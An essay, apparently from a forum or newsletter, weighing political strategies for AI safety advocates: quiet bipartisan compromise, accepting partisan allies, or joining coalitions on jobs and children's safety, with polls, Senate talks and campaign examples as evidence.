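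Staying nonpartisan is a separate aim from staying quiet, although the same people often want both. Writers on forums for AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have suggested ways to keep the issue from becoming identified with either party. Advocates could describe it as a technical problem, give journalists on the left and right the same early access to research, and keep a polite distance from campaigns against biased algorithms, which many conservatives regard as left-wing. AI companies could report accidents to a confidential database, as pilots do, so that experts from different companies work from the same facts.

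These suggestions stem from a fear that one party might come to oppose AI safety altogether. Gun control is a possible precedent. It became far more partisan after 1977, when hardline members took over the National Rifle Association at its convention in Cincinnati. Yet majorities in both parties still support keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. A party split over AI would probably also leave some rules that both parties support. Whether those rules would be enough depends on how strict they need to be, and people who expect catastrophe think they need to be very strict.

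The plan for quiet compromise relies on three assumptions: that advocates can control how much attention AI gets, that the companies are willing to compromise, and that elected officials will do something useful with the time.

Public attention to AI is already beyond anyone's control. The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for government tripled in ten months, and towns across ten states voted on data centres. Leicht suggests that donors could pay to keep politicians focused on other subjects, but they can't stop the public from noticing a data centre or an escaped AI agent.

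Senate talks on AI safety in September 2026 gave an early indication of how compromise fares under pressure. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far a safety bill should go, although the bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

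The talks stalled just as public alarm was growing, as Leicht would predict. But the senators already disagreed about how strict the law should be, and less public alarm wouldn't have settled that. The election was also five weeks away, which is a poor time to finish any bill.

Leicht would warn companies that refuse to compromise that if they block moderate rules now, public anger will bring much harsher ones from populists later. The warning is sensible, but it means his quiet strategy depends on other people rousing the public. If every advocate took his advice, the companies would have little to fear.

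Leicht himself also raises a democratic objection, that keeping an issue from the public until insiders have settled it denies people a say. He answers that voters can judge the results at the next presidential election. That works for a law Congress can repeal, but it is less convincing for a technology that might cause irreversible harm before the election.

Secrecy can also harm the advocates who practise it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, blames closed-door lobbying for distrust of the AI safety field on both the left and the right. It cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who named insularity and overly theoretical arguments among the field's biggest mistakes.

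A British campaign shows that advocates can seek public attention and remain nonpartisan. The campaign group ControlAI advertises to the public and cold-emails politicians. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. Some people had advised the group to talk about current issues instead.

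That is good evidence that politicians will listen to the original demand without a more popular cause attached, but weaker evidence that they will act on it. Lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be interested, the House of Commons alone has 650 members, and signing a statement is much easier than voting for a binding law that a government opposes. Alfour was also describing his own organisation's success.

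### Accepting partisan allies

The journalist Garrison Lovely, posting on LessWrong as garrison (2026), thinks the fear of partisanship is mostly mistaken. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, he argues that taking up a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. He agrees it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, but he doesn't expect partisan support from the left to cause that.

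His examples come from recent American politics. Trump retreated on tariffs and on his deployment of federal immigration agents in Minneapolis because the policies were unpopular, and he did so while Democrats were fiercely attacking both. Republican attacks on Biden's handling of the border didn't push him towards a looser policy, since voters sided with the Republicans. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read car number plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him about the cameras.

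Lovely also points out that Trump will probably be president for two more years and may be the only person who could order a halt to advanced AI development. He argues that the way to influence Trump is to make the issue much bigger, and many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan. Lovely wants donors to fund groups on the right as well. He says most groups will accept money from a donor who also supports their opponents, except perhaps when the donor is a famous partisan such as George Soros or Charles Koch.

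In the electorate of 100 voters described earlier, a partisan ally helps the cause of caution only if it wins over more voters in its own party than it drives away in the other. Party P has 15 supporters who want speed, and Party Q has 30 who want caution. Suppose P adopts caution, a share f of its 15 dissenters accept the change, and a share g of Q's 30 cautious voters abandon caution because it is now the other party's position. Support for caution changes from 65 to 65 + 15f − 30g, so it rises only if g is less than half of f. With f at 0.4, support rises to 68 if g is 0.1 but falls to 59 if g is also 0.4.

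Lovely in effect assumes that g is close to zero when a cause is popular enough. Polls give him some support. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium in March 2026, and in June 82% of Republicans still agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious. But many of those Republicans may never have connected the question with Sanders. Researchers could test that assumption by describing the same safety rule to different groups as Sanders's idea, as Hawley's idea, or without naming a politician.

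Popularity alone did not keep climate change from becoming a partisan issue. Most strong Republicans expressed worry about global warming before Clinton's campaign in 1997, and the parties still moved apart. People can also judge tariffs and immigration raids from their own shopping bills and streets, but few voters can check a forecast about superintelligence, so they have more reason to rely on their party.

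Another problem with the tariff example is that investors may have influenced Trump more than Democrats did. He suspended many of his new tariffs in April 2025 after share and bond prices fell sharply. With AI, investors would be on the opposing side. Lovely himself expects it to be exceedingly difficult to persuade Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

Advocates might avoid part of the danger by seeking allies in both parties at once. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, another forum post, recommends working to elect a president from either party who takes the risk seriously. It predicts that every candidate will talk about caution in the general election, so the primaries are the time to find out who is sincere. Such a president could slow development without waiting for Congress. If both nominees were sincere, neither party's voters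 would have a cue from their nominee to oppose safety rules.

Readers of the post were doubtful. One replied that people worried about AI are one of countless niche groups that each think their own cause matters most, and that successful politicians learn to ignore such groups. Another reviewed the likely candidates and found few who had a real chance of winning and were clearly concerned about catastrophe. By this reader's account, Ocasio-Cortez has proposed the most drastic limits but dismisses the idea that AI itself is an existential threat, while Vice President Vance has read the *AI 2027* scenario and favours rapid development. Candidates' policies therefore don't reliably show whether they share the worry, and a president who doesn't share it could easily trade the policy away.

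### Joining a stronger conflict

Other advocates would start with the issues people are already angry about. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that organised constituencies will decide what the law contains. If the safety community stays out of ordinary politics, he warns, "its concerns will be left out". John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says his main concern is extinction, but that advocates have to take "side roads". He wants them to seek out people worried about their children or a nearby data centre.

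The best evidence for this approach is about which messages mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race, with several speakers and signs about superintelligence, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

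The test measured which message moves people, but advocates also need to know what those people will demand afterwards. A parent who joins because of chatbots may stop campaigning once a chatbot law passes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that concern about everyday harms can create demand for structural measures that also reduce larger risks. Some measures will do this, such as making companies liable for harm, but others won't, such as reminding teenagers that a chatbot isn't human.

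Leicht told Transformer that an AI safety movement trying to address everyone's worries could end up dropping extinction risk. The article argues that extinction already ranks at the bottom of the public's concerns, so advocates may need a coalition to get it into law at all. This is only partly right, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover catastrophic risk even though no mass movement about extinction got it included. Advocates who join a larger coalition therefore do have something to lose.

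Whether advocates can keep their demand depends on how much their partners need them. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. A bill on children and chatbots with 75 supporters would still pass if ten of them withdrew because it lacked a clause on testing dangerous models. But if a bill to protect workers had only 52 supporters, ten more senators who care mainly about dangerous models could demand a testing clause in exchange for their votes.

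Choosing a partner is difficult because the most popular cause usually needs help the least. The GUARD Act on children and chatbots won a unanimous committee vote without support from a campaign about extinction. Workers' groups need more Republican votes. A nonpartisan safety campaign might be able to win those votes, but not if Republicans came to see it as part of the labour movement. A safety group still has some leverage with popular bills, because they can need other kinds of help, such as money or a senator willing to press for a floor vote.

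A group also has to bargain before the vote, because it loses its leverage once its partners have what they want. Leicht suggests starting even earlier. He thinks that instead of recruiting Sanders with talk of extinction, advocates should have worked out in advance what a democratic socialist could usefully propose on AI and workers, and had the text ready when politicians came looking for it. The same method would work for a testing clause, and it wouldn't require a mass movement to understand the details.

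It is also hard to control what members of a broad movement say in public. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its work with the public and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the words. Having many allies who talk this way would hurt a nonpartisan group that depends on its reputation with experts and legislators.

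The three strategies also interfere with one another. A senator negotiating quietly with a company will find it harder to compromise while a partisan group runs advertisements about the same bill. Even if advocates divide the work among organisations, voters and reporters may not distinguish between a group that wants Republican votes and one that wants Democrats to run against the industry, especially if the same donors fund both.

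### Who counts as the losing side

Schattschneider's warning about diehards who become a permanently isolated minority seems to be a reason for advocates to join a stronger conflict. If they keep talking about extinction while everyone else argues about jobs and electricity bills, they could spend years winning debates that no longer affect any decisions.

By his reasoning, a majority should do nearly the opposite and protect the issue that unites it. In polls, large majorities in both parties want controls on the most dangerous AI. Judging by those polls, advocates of such controls should be wary of tying them to union agreements or local zoning, which would divide their supporters.

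However, they are a majority only in polls. Few of them base their vote on the issue, and in Congress the advocates are still much closer to Schattschneider's defeated side. It may therefore be sensible for advocates to offer the public a plain case about losing control, separate from other causes, while bargaining with those causes to win over legislators. That would be difficult to sustain, because legislators make their bargains in public and voters learn about an issue partly from the other causes linked to it.

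An isolated minority can also gain allies later. SANE, the campaign against nuclear weapons, still had an organisation when fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, and in 1987 it merged with the much larger Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign.
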